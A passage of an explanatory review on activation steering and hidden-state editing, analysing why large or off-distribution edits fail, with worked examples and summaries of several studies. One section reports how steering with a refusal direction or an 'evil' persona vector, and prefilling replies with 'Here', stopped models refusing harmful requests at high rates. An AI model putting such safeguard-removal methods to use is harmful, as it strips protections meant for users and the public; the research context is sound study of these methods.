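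Editing fewer tokens is another way to limit side effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied COAST and plain addition to four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five tasks, including sentiment, politeness and the format of final answers. Steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the control of steering every token and generally preserved more of the models' other abilities. A brief edit at the start still influenced the format of an answer that came after long reasoning.

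## When do off-distribution edits work anyway?

Off-distribution edits can work when the later layers ignore the unnatural part of the change or happen to respond to it as intended. A classifier can become more accurate after edits that visibly move its hidden states outside the region of natural states, and a language model can write fluently from hidden states that no prompt produces. But an edit can also succeed by triggering a computation that the network never performs on natural inputs, so a correct output doesn't show that the edit used the network's usual mechanism.

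### Stronger edits that kept helping

Laguna and colleagues tested their probe-guided edits on classifiers trained without concept labels. In the most controlled test, they generated 50,000 artificial examples. Each had 1500 input numbers, 30 yes-or-no concepts that depended on the inputs, and a yes-or-no answer that depended only on the concepts. They trained a small network to predict the answer from the inputs, then edited its third-layer hidden states to agree with the true values of randomly chosen concepts. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. The AUROC was 0.686 without edits (chance is 0.5), and the edits raised it.

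The higher the setting λ, the more the edit favours agreement with the probe over closeness to the original state. Laguna and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of one batch of states before and after editing. At λ = 0.2 the edited states mostly stayed near the originals, but at λ = 0.4 many were outside the originals' region. The edits still became more effective as λ rose from 0.2 to 3.2, and the same happened on photographs of 50 animal species. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, twice the value at which the shift was visible.

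Edit magnitudes don't necessarily vary 16-fold across this 16-fold range of λ. As an illustration, the table applies the same settings to the one-concept example from the start, where the probe's weights have length 5 and the state begins at a score of −5.

| λ | Probe's final probability | Edit magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 1.22 |
| 1.6 | 87.5% | 1.39 |
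| 3.2 | 93.8% | 1.54 |

The state doesn't move at λ = 0.2, but at λ = 0.4 it moves two-thirds as far as it does at λ = 3.2. The numbers would differ with 30 concepts and another probe, but the pattern resembles the sudden shift in the plot. So the experiment shows that edits kept working after they left the region of natural states, but not that they would keep working however far they went.

Leaving the region of natural states may still have made these edits less effective. Laguna and colleagues didn't compare them with edits that changed the concepts equally but ended at natural states. There was room for improvement, since a nonlinear probe made the edits more effective on both datasets.

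### A different measure of closeness

When Laguna and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the original and edited states, edits helped the original classifiers visibly less on the artificial data and the animal photographs. On the photographs, the edits slightly lowered AUROC.

The results may have been poor because cosine distance restrains the edit much less than Euclidean distance does. For a state of length 10, a sideways edit of length 2 has a Euclidean distance of 2 but a cosine distance of only 0.019. Lengthening a state without changing its direction has a cosine distance of zero. If λ stayed at its usual value of 0.8, the edits could have gone much further than before. The poor results would then fit the off-distribution hypothesis, but Laguna and colleagues didn't report where the edited states ended up.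 They suggest that the distance has to suit the network's hidden space.

### Chest X-rays and retrained later layers

Edits to the original networks didn't improve predictions on two collections of chest X-rays. The networks predicted whether an image showed any finding, and the edits supplied the true values of 13 concepts, such as fracture, oedema and pneumonia. These values should have been very informative, since a fracture or pneumonia is itself a finding. The edits helped only after Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the networks.

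Fine-tuning adjusted the later layers so that edited hidden states led to the correct answer. For each batch of images, the hidden states were edited to agree with the true values of a randomly chosen half of the concepts. After fine-tuning, edits improved predictions on test images and worked better than corrections to a concept bottleneck model.

The table compares one X-ray collection with three other datasets. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and Laguna and colleagues used other models to generate its concept labels.

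| Data | Probe's AUROC on concepts | Did edits help the original network? | Network's AUROC without edits, original | Network's AUROC without edits, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.716 | Yes | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Animals | 0.991 | Yes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.713 | Yes | 0.879 | 0.873 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.743 | No | 0.789 | 0.808 |

A weak probe can't fully explain why edits failed on X-rays, because they worked on two datasets where the probe was slightly weaker. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the original X-ray networks may not have relied much on these concepts. A network can predict well from other features of an image, and changing a concept it doesn't use will have little effect, however natural the edited state is.

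Fine-tuning left the earlier layers and the probe unchanged, so the same X-ray with the same corrections produces the same edited state before and after fine-tuning, at the same distance from the natural states. Only the later layers' response to that state changed, which means distance alone can't determine whether an edit works.

The change has two possible explanations. The later layers may have learned to process edited states that they previously handled badly, which would support the off-distribution hypothesis. Or they may have learned to rely more on the concepts, in which case the original problem was that the layers ignored the concepts. Training encourages both, because every edited state is unfamiliar at first and contains true concept values that help predict the answer.

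The scores on unedited images are weak evidence that fine-tuning made the models rely more on concepts. Fine-tuning raised AUROC on unedited X-rays from 0.789 to 0.808, so it changed more than the response to unusual states. Additional training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since two other ways of fine-tuning on the same labelled images gave 0.785 and 0.773. On bird photographs, however, performance without edits fell visibly after fine-tuning.

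Testing small edits that stay within the natural distribution could show why fine-tuning strengthens the model's response to edits. If the response to these small edits also grew stronger, the later layers would have come to rely more on the concepts. If only the response to larger edits improved, the later layers would have learned to handle unusual states.

### Changes that the later layers ignore

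Grant and colleagues explain how an edited state can be far from natural ones without affecting the output. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of weights W. If Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding any of these vectors to a hidden state, however long the vector, leaves the result of multiplying by W unchanged. For example, a unit that adds two coordinates gives the same result if one rises by 5 and the other falls by 5. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything after the edited layer. A change belongs to the behavioural null space if adding it to any state in a chosen set leaves the network's output the same.

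In transformers, adding a long vector can still do harm even if the next module's weights are insensitive to its direction, because normalisation shrinks the rest of the state. For the vector to be harmless, every later module would also have to be insensitive to it.

An edit can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of the value it changes. Suppose two coordinates rise together in natural states, such as (1, 1) and (4, 4). Copying the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (4, 4) gives (4, 1), which may never occur naturally, but the output stays the same because the second coordinate is still positive. Overshooting would be harmless too, because raising the second coordinate from −1 to 15 would have the same effect as raising it to 1. This could explain why some edits still work at high strength, although Laguna and colleagues didn't test whether their classifiers behaved this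 way.

Whether an off-distribution edit is harmless also depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. If an edit raises one coordinate by 5 and lowers another by 5, it is harmless to a claim about their sum, which stays the same, but misleading for a claim about either coordinate's contribution, since both have changed.

In another example, Grant and colleagues show that natural variation along a coordinate can be harmless while an edit along it is not. A layer computes

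y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

In every natural state, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The natural state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1. Copying the second coordinate from another natural state, (3, 3, −1, −1), produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The edit reverses the decision by changing a coordinate that has no net effect in natural states. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

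In one proposed test of a real edit, the experimenter finds the edited state's nearest natural neighbours from the intended class and fits a flat patch to them. The departure is the part of the edited state that lies outside this patch. The experimenter adds the departure to many natural states and calls it harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. The reliability of the result depends on the set of states tested.

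### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which a mean shift gives the right answer in the wrong way. The hidden state has four coordinates and feeds three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean shift from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

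| State | Coordinates | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the mean shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the mean shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

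After the mean shift, both B states score as A. For B1, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for every natural state. The circuit normally recognises class A through u₁ and u₂, so someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had used that mechanism. Grant and colleagues call u₃ a hidden pathway.

The paper attributes the flip to the hidden pathway in general, but its numbers show this only for B1. The edited version of B2 uses u₁, just as A1 does. Both edited states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so nearest-neighbour distance doesn't reveal which one used the hidden pathway.

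A much larger edit can have no effect on the same circuit. The vector (1, 0, 2.5, −1.5) is in the null space of the circuit's weights, so adding 100 times this vector to A1 moves the state by about 308 but leaves its score at 0.25.

### A convex hull is not the support

Grant and colleagues check their interpretation by projecting the edited states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A states. With only two class-A states, the hull is the line segment between them. Both edited states project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). There the silent unit switches off and the score falls to zero, so the decision no longer flips. They take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural states.

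But the midpoint is itself unnatural, because the support of class A in this example is only A1 and A2. Although the midpoint is the class mean, the circuit doesn't classify it as class A, and it is the only point on the segment with a score of zero. The projection also undoes the edit to B2, which never used the hidden pathway. So if a flip disappears after projection, that doesn't show that a hidden pathway caused it.

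A transport map would avoid both problems here. It could send B1 to A1 and B2 to A2, giving scores of 0.25 and 0.5 with u₃ inactive both times. The projection fails because natural states can lie on either side of a region that the network doesn't use, as with the target clusters that have a gap between them.

### Failures that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway may cause no trouble on the inputs an experimenter tests and then change the output elsewhere. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number x that comes from the context. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins ties:

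- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + x − 1

For the edited version of B1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores x − 0.5. The circuit predicts A when x is at most 0.75 and C when x is higher. No natural state leads to C unless x is above 1.25, so when x is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit produces an answer that neither class would give naturally. An experiment that used only values of x up to 0.75 would not have revealed this problem.

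Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes and recommend testing edits in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context. The mechanism might not matter to a doctor correcting a classifier if the corrections help reliably on patients like hers, but dormant changes make it harder to know how far that reliability extends.

### States that no prompt can produce

Every hidden state in the ReLU circuit is a made-up point, but in a real language model we can ask whether any prompt could produce an edited state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt could. The title refers to the map from prompts to hidden states, which would be surjective if every state came from some prompt.

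A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one state at a given layer and token, so these states are isolated points in a continuous space. For the first token, adding a steering vector to one of these states produces another only if the vector equals the exact difference between them. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling any such difference.

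The proof is more complicated for later tokens because steering also changes the earlier states they depend on. The squared distance between a steered state and a natural one is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, so for each pair of prompts it is enough to construct one set of weights for which the states differ. The states then have zero probability of matching when the weights are chosen at random.

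Developers compute practical steering vectors from the model they steer, so the vectors aren't random. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to the difference of class means. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token and continues steering, the states almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorems assume that the model's feed-forward modules use smooth functions such as GELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU. They also assume that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of steps. This last assumption relies on an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states.

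For the difference of class means, each class also needs at least two prompts. The prompts must vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a class. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions, but prompts to chat models usually begin with the same template tokens. The result may still hold, because the part of the proof that compares final tokens isn't affected if both classes end in the same token.

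The assumption of exact real numbers matters more. Suppose a state has 4096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most about 10^19,728 values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20,000 prompts of 4000 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. This doesn't show that any steered state has a matching prompt, but counting alone no longer rules one out. Mishra and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover rounding to a limited set of values, though their empirical results also held in a model with 4-bit numbers.

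### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce edited hidden states in three models from 2024 and 2025 with up to about 1 billion parameters. They removed a refusal direction in one test and added an "evil" persona vector in the other, using ten prompts for each. The search algorithm, SipIt, tried every vocabulary token at the first position until one reproduced the recorded state, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from unedited states in every model, but found no match for the edited states even at the first token.

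That failure was almost guaranteed, because the first position has only as many natural states as the vocabulary has entries, and a state shifted by nearly any added vector would match none of them. The distances are more informative, because the steered states were far from even the closest candidates. When Mishra and colleagues chose the closest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, and running it produced the unsteered reply.

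The search also assumed that the matching prompt had the same length as the original. To relax this assumption, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B refused less often, as it does under steering, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples rose. This growing distance is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a long prefix is likely to change later states whatever it contains, but it does show that similar behaviour can come from quite different states.

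### Unreachable states that still give useful output

Mishra and colleagues also tested models on 572 harmful requests and measured how often steering stopped them from refusing. For comparison, they forced each reply to begin with the word "Here", which changes the text but doesn't edit the hidden states. One of the models had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist harmful changes to its hidden states.

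| Model | No intervention | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The percentages come from searching replies for particular phrases, so they don't measure coherence, but the sample replies are fluent and address the request. Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering doesn't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt. The last row supports this, at least for the one textual method they tried on that model.

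Steering worked even though the theorems imply that its states almost surely match no prompt's. The theorems hold for edits of any strength. A steering vector scaled down to a billionth of its length would also almost surely produce a state that no prompt produces, yet it would have no noticeable effect on the output. Even the average of two natural states is unlikely to match any prompt's state exactly. Edits that do nothing, edits that work and edits that ruin the text all produce states that are unreachable in this strict sense, so unreachability alone can't explain why some edits fail.

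An explanation of why off-distribution edits work must depend on how far the edited state is from natural ones, or on what the later layers compute from it. The theorems cover neither, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to the state produced by some real prompt.

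## Do large edits fail because they leave the distribution?

Leaving the natural distribution may explain some failures of large edits, but most of the evidence is indirect. A longer edit usually takes a hidden state further from natural ones, but it also adds more of the concept, enlarges any side effects and overshoots on more inputs. Leaving the distribution doesn't always cause failure, since some classifier edits kept working after they moved hidden states outside the natural region. Text got worse when edits went beyond full transport, but those edits both moved states further from natural ones and added more of the concept, so either could be the cause.

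### What else changes as an edit grows

The off-distribution hypothesis predicts that if two edits change the concept equally and have the same side effects, the one that ends at an unnatural state does more damage. Four rival explanations don't depend on whether the edited state is natural.

The first way a large edit can fail is by crowding out everything else the state encodes. Suppose a linear output head reads the next word directly from the edited state. Before the edit, the correct word has a logit of 3 and the concept's word has a logit of 0, so the correct word gets 95% of their combined probability. An edit that raises the concept word's logit by 6 gives the concept word 95% instead. This failure doesn't depend on leaving the distribution, because the head applies the same weights to every state and would produce the same wrong word from a natural state with the same two logits.

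Large edits might instead fail because of entanglement, where moving along the concept direction also changes other features. If another feature changes by 0.2 for every unit of movement along the concept direction, a step of 2 changes it by 0.4 and a step of 20 changes it by 4. The longer step could ruin the text even if the feature's new value is common on natural inputs.

Local sensitivity means that the output responds very strongly to movement in a few directions, even close to natural states. A small part of the edit can then cause most of the damage. Finally, the same edit strength may suit some inputs and not others. As the strength rises, it becomes too high for more and more inputs, so average quality can fall smoothly even if each reply goes abruptly from good to bad.

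These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different remedies:

| Explanation | What should reduce the damage |
|---|---|
| Off-distribution state | Ending at a natural state with the same amount of the concept |
| Crowding out | Adding less of the concept |
| Entanglement | Using a direction that leaves other features alone |
| Local sensitivity | Removing the part of the edit along sensitive directions |
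| Unsuitable strength | Choosing the strength separately for each input |

### When the concept replaces the task

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a pattern that partly fits crowding out. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to personality traits and impressions of famous people. A language model judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

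Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the behaviour as a written instruction. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with written instructions. Steered models often dropped the user's question and turned entirely to the trait, as one would expect if the concept had more influence on the output than the task did.

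However, the trait score rose only at first. For most behaviours it peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In the linear example, a stronger edit can only raise the concept word's probability, so the decline in the trait needs another explanation, such as disrupted computation in later layers. The judge may also have scored the trait low because the text was garbled.

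Some failures had more to do with what a steering vector can supply than with leaving the distribution. Steering scored slightly higher than written instructions to the same model on personality traits (90.8 compared with 87.9), but much lower on public figures (51.4 compared with 89.1). Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and Bas and Novak suggest that steering struggles to add knowledge the context hasn't already activated.

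They also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before quality collapsed. More data reduces the random error in a vector, which could prevent unwanted side effects. But it also makes the vector shorter, so the same strength setting produces a smaller edit. For example, suppose the true difference between two classes has length 10 and each of 4096 coordinates varies independently with standard deviation 1. A vector estimated from 10 examples per class would typically have length 30, while one from 100 per class would have length 13.5. The higher usable strength might only compensate for the shorter vector.

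### The validity-decay model

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expressed the off-distribution explanation in equations. They edited one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one of Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024. Some edits added a vector, while others changed a weight matrix, either directly or through LoRA, a compact way of storing such a change. A multiplier m set the strength of each edit.

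Each question came with two prepared answers, one that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite. If the edited model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

preference = ln(P₊/P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which of two prepared answers the model is more likely to give. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, but it counts only those two answers, so a fluent, relevant reply in different words lowers it just as nonsense does.

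Preference rose roughly in proportion to m at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the edit grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues assume that natural states lie near a region they call the activation manifold. They then define a validity D, between 0 and 1, that describes how well the later layers can process a state:

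D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, L sets how far the edit can go before validity drops much, and p sets how quickly it drops after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The fitted curves are

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

where the remaining letters are constants. The first equation combines a gain proportional to the strength with a loss of validity, while the second contains only the loss.

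The curves fit well. Averaged over three datasets, R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) was between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.98 and 0.99 for utility, depending on the model and type of edit. The lowest R² for any individual fit was 0.83. Most fits to separate test questions also had an R² above 0.95, although one preference fit had an R² of only 0.70. But Xu and colleagues refitted the curves to the test questions, so these fits don't show whether the original curves could predict new data.

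The fit does not measure how far a state is from natural ones. Xu and colleagues assume that this distance grows with the strength, that validity falls with distance, and that lost validity causes most of the decline. They estimate m₀, L and p by fitting curves to answer probabilities at different strengths. A utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants, and a preference curve has nine, or eight if its two halves must meet at m = 0. With so much freedom, many smooth curves with a single peak would fit well.

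### The same equations from normalisation

Crowding out through normalisation leads to the same equations. Suppose a state of length r receives an edit of length m at right angles to it. The sum has length √(r² + m²), so after rescaling, the original content keeps this fraction of its former weight:

r/√(r² + m²) = (1 + m²/r²)^(−1/2)

This is D(m) with m₀ = 0, L = r² and p = ½. A linear readout of the original content gives the equation for utility, and a linear readout of the concept gives the equation for preference. If the edit isn't orthogonal to the state, the formula has the same form but peaks at a different strength.

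The table shows the values for edits of different lengths in an illustrative calculation. The last column gives the concept's contribution after rescaling, as a fraction of its maximum possible value.

| Edit length ÷ state length | Weight of original content | Contribution of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

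The concept's contribution rises quickly and levels off while the original content fades, much like the measured curves. The calculation does not depend on whether the edited state is natural. It is a simplification, because real models rescale the state many times and add to it in between. A good fit to these equations does not distinguish crowding out from an off-distribution failure. A fitted p far from ½ would be evidence against this simple version, but not against every form of crowding out.

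A slight edit sometimes increased utility. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the unedited state may not lie exactly on the manifold. Normalisation could also explain it. The edit may cancel some of the concept already in the state, which shortens the state, so rescaling gives the rest more weight.

They used their analysis to design SPLIT, a training method that favours the answer that expresses the concept while keeping both prepared answers likely. On Gemma, vectors trained this way scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative. SPLIT's objective doesn't include distance from natural states, so this improvement doesn't show that staying near them helps.

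One could test the validity-decay model by measuring the edited state's distance from natural states at every strength and using it in place of the fitted D(m). If distance explains the loss of utility, a single function of distance should predict that loss for different vectors in the same layer. Two edits of equal length should then do different amounts of damage if one ends further from natural states.

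### Removing the most sensitive directions

Two edits can have almost the same direction and length and still have opposite effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports this for three 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in experiments on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. For each task, the researchers built a mean-shift vector from 20 pairs of examples, then calculated how sensitive the model's first word was to changes in that vector.

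They used a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of a chosen first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the entries of v. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The researchers call the directions of greatest curvature sharp, and remove the part of v along the 15 sharpest:

v′ = v − Pv

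Here Pv is the projection of v onto those directions. Its length was usually 10% to 22% of the length of v, which is 1% to 5% when both lengths are squared. The cosine between the original and cleaned vectors was above 0.974.

The cleaned vector gave better results than the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text. The difference was largest for vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests, which the researchers applied at a strength of 5:

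| Model | Refusals, no steering | Refusals, original vector | Refusals, cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover different layers. These percentages come from keyword matching, with a classifier to settle unclear cases. This method missed many refusals by the third model, Mistral 7B. When a language model judged the responses instead, Mistral's refusal rate was 52% without steering, 68% with the original vector and 88% with the cleaned one. In one Qwen experiment, removing a single direction raised refusals from 44% to 90%.

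These results are the best evidence here for local sensitivity. On the earlier scale, where the class averages are −1 and +1, an edit of strength 5 moves the average state without the concept to +9 with the original vector and to between +8.5 and +8.9 with the cleaned one. Both edits go far past the average state with the concept, so extreme position along the concept direction can't explain why one reduces refusals and the other increases them.

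A small component of v can account for most of the total curvature, vᵀHv. For example, if curvature is 100 along the sharp directions and 1 along all others, a component with only 2% of the squared length contributes 67% of the total. However, the measured curvature applies to an edit of strength 1, and the generation tests used strengths of 3 and 5, so the calculation doesn't guarantee what happens in those tests.

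The experiment doesn't rule out the off-distribution explanation, because the researchers didn't measure how natural the edited states were. Suppose an edit has length 10 and 2.6% of its squared length lies along sharp directions, where natural states have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 in all other directions. The edit's Mahalanobis length is then 18.9, but removing the sharp component lowers it to 9.9. Under these assumptions, the cleaned edit would produce a much more natural state.

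As noted earlier, the sharp directions differ from those of greatest natural variation. That doesn't settle the question, because natural states could still vary unusually little along the sharp directions.

Entanglement could also explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that sharp directions pick up features such as wording and response format, which may be correlated with the intended behaviour in the wrong way. Removing those directions would then correct a side effect as well as reduce sensitivity.

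When the researchers steered only along the sharp component, between 53% and 100% of inputs favoured the wrong first word. This is less informative than it appears, because random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most cases. The formula for these rates also doesn't subtract the unedited model's preference, so an input can count as reversed even if steering didn't change which word the model preferred.

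On Llama, the full vector and the sharp component alone changed next-word probabilities by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that the sharp component, which accounts for 2.6% of the vector's squared length, caused nearly all of the change. However, they rescaled the component before testing it. If they scaled it to the full vector's length, it was about six times longer than it is within that vector. Removing the component from the full vector gave better evidence, reducing the change by a factor of three to four.

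### Failures at ordinary strengths

Some steering failures occur without a large edit. Braun applied mean-shift vectors to the 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, where 1 is the full mean shift. The tests covered 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality, usually with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it.

For each test question, Braun compared the logits of two possible answers before and after steering. One measure of reliability was the share of questions on which steering moved the model towards the wrong answer. Braun could then examine which properties of the natural hidden states predict unreliable steering.

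One such property is directional agreement. Each training question has a difference vector between the hidden states for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If three-quarters of the questions need a shift of +1 and the rest need a shift of −1, the average is +0.5, which moves a quarter of them the wrong way at every positive strength. A stronger edit moves those questions further in the wrong direction, whether or not it leaves the natural distribution. (This is an illustrative example.)

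The other predictor is the separation between the two classes along the steering direction, which, as noted earlier, is greater for behaviours that are easy to steer. Braun measures it with

d′ = |difference of class means| / √(average of the two class variances)

If the averages are at −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class gives d′ = 4, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1.

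Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). But they measured separation as the difference between class averages without dividing it by the spread within each class, so classes that overlap a lot could still score as well separated. They also scored open-ended replies, in which a model can lose coherence, while Braun compared only two answer choices.

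Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because it uses one straight direction for a concept that the model represents in a more complicated way. This supports a version of the unsuitable-strength explanation, in which different inputs may need different directions as well as different strengths. It does little to explain why very large edits turn text into nonsense, because Braun used modest strengths and didn't measure coherence.

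### Training edits to stay close to natural states

A more direct test is to reduce the departure and see whether the edits improve. Grant and colleagues did this with distributed alignment search, the coordinate-copying method described earlier. They added a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. Its target h is the average of natural states that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce. For an edited state z′, the penalty is

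½‖z′ − h‖² − ½ cos(z′, h)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight ε scales the penalty relative to the usual objective, which rewards only the intended answer.

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε brought the edited states closer to natural ones, as measured by earth mover's distance, while accuracy stayed the same or perhaps improved slightly. The edits therefore didn't need to go as far from natural states as they had. But the edits already worked well without the penalty, so this experiment couldn't show that the extra distance had caused failures.

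The target may not be natural either. The small ReLU circuit described earlier didn't classify the average of the natural class-A states as A. Pulling edited states towards such an average could also make them less varied than natural states.

The evidence that distance predicts failure comes from the artificial task with ten classes. Grant and colleagues divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, trained a network and a rotation on one group, then tested the rotation on the other. Rotations trained with a version of the penalty restricted to the edited coordinates transferred better than those trained only to produce the right answers.

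They then fitted a straight line predicting transfer accuracy from the earth mover's distance during training. As noted earlier, this fit accounted for 73% of the variation across 30 runs (R² = 0.73). Its slope was −0.34, but the practical size of the effect depends on how much the distances varied. If accuracy is expressed as a fraction, the earlier reduction in distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of only 0.85 percentage points, although distances in the transfer runs may have been larger.

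The two training objectives could also create the correlation by themselves. Suppose half the runs used each objective, and distance was unrelated to accuracy among runs with the same objective. R² would still be 0.73 if the two groups' averages were about 4.8 within-group standard deviations apart on both measures. A gap that large is plausible, since the two distances in the earlier comparison differed by far more than their reported uncertainties of 0.003 and 0.001. Checking the relationship separately for each objective would help rule this out.

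Even if the relationship in this task is causal, it might not hold in language models. The artificial states have only two meaningful coordinates, and the experimenters know which values each class should have. A language model's hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and a distance calculated over all of them may mostly reflect changes that don't affect the output. The task also measures accuracy on new classes rather than whether a model can write coherent text after a large edit.

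### Experiments that would separate the causes

A basic experiment needs three edits. Suppose natural states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and each edit starts from the mean. The first edit moves the state a small distance along the concept direction. The second makes the same move but also moves the state in an unrelated direction. The third moves the state the same total distance as the second, but entirely along the concept direction.

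| Edit | Change in concept | Unrelated change | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small, with an unrelated change | 2 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Large | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The first two edits change the concept equally, but the second is less natural. If it does more damage, the extra departure from the distribution may be harmful. The last two are equally far from the mean, so a difference in damage between them would suggest that the amount of the concept matters too. Experimenters would need to use several measures of naturalness and repeat the test with many unrelated directions, because a few may be unusually sensitive or affect something important.

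Aparin and Gaintseva varied the norm while holding the angular concept score fixed. Their experiment is close to the first comparison, but it doesn't show whether departures in direction cause the damage.

Real states with a high level of the concept provide another control. An experimenter could run the negative restaurant review from the earlier example through the model and replace its hidden state at one layer with the state from a positive version that differs only in sentiment. In a separate run, the experimenter would edit the negative review's state until its position along the concept direction matched that of the positive review's state.

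If both replacements damage the reply equally, unnaturalness is probably not the main problem. The concept may be displacing other content, or the new state may conflict with what the model has already stored about the negative review. If the edited state does more damage, the cause could be its departure from natural states or its side effects on other features. To distinguish these, the experimenter could also insert natural states with the same side effects. Inserting the state from a paraphrase of the negative review would show how much damage the replacement itself causes.

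A separate control is needed to test whether edits fail because their strength doesn't suit every input. The experimenter could adjust the strength for each input so that every edited state reaches the same concept score, then compare the results with those of a fixed-strength edit that has the same average score. If adjusting the strength for each input removes most of the failures, overshooting on some inputs probably caused them. The edited states' distance from natural ones still needs to be measured in both cases, because reducing overshoot may also make the states more natural.

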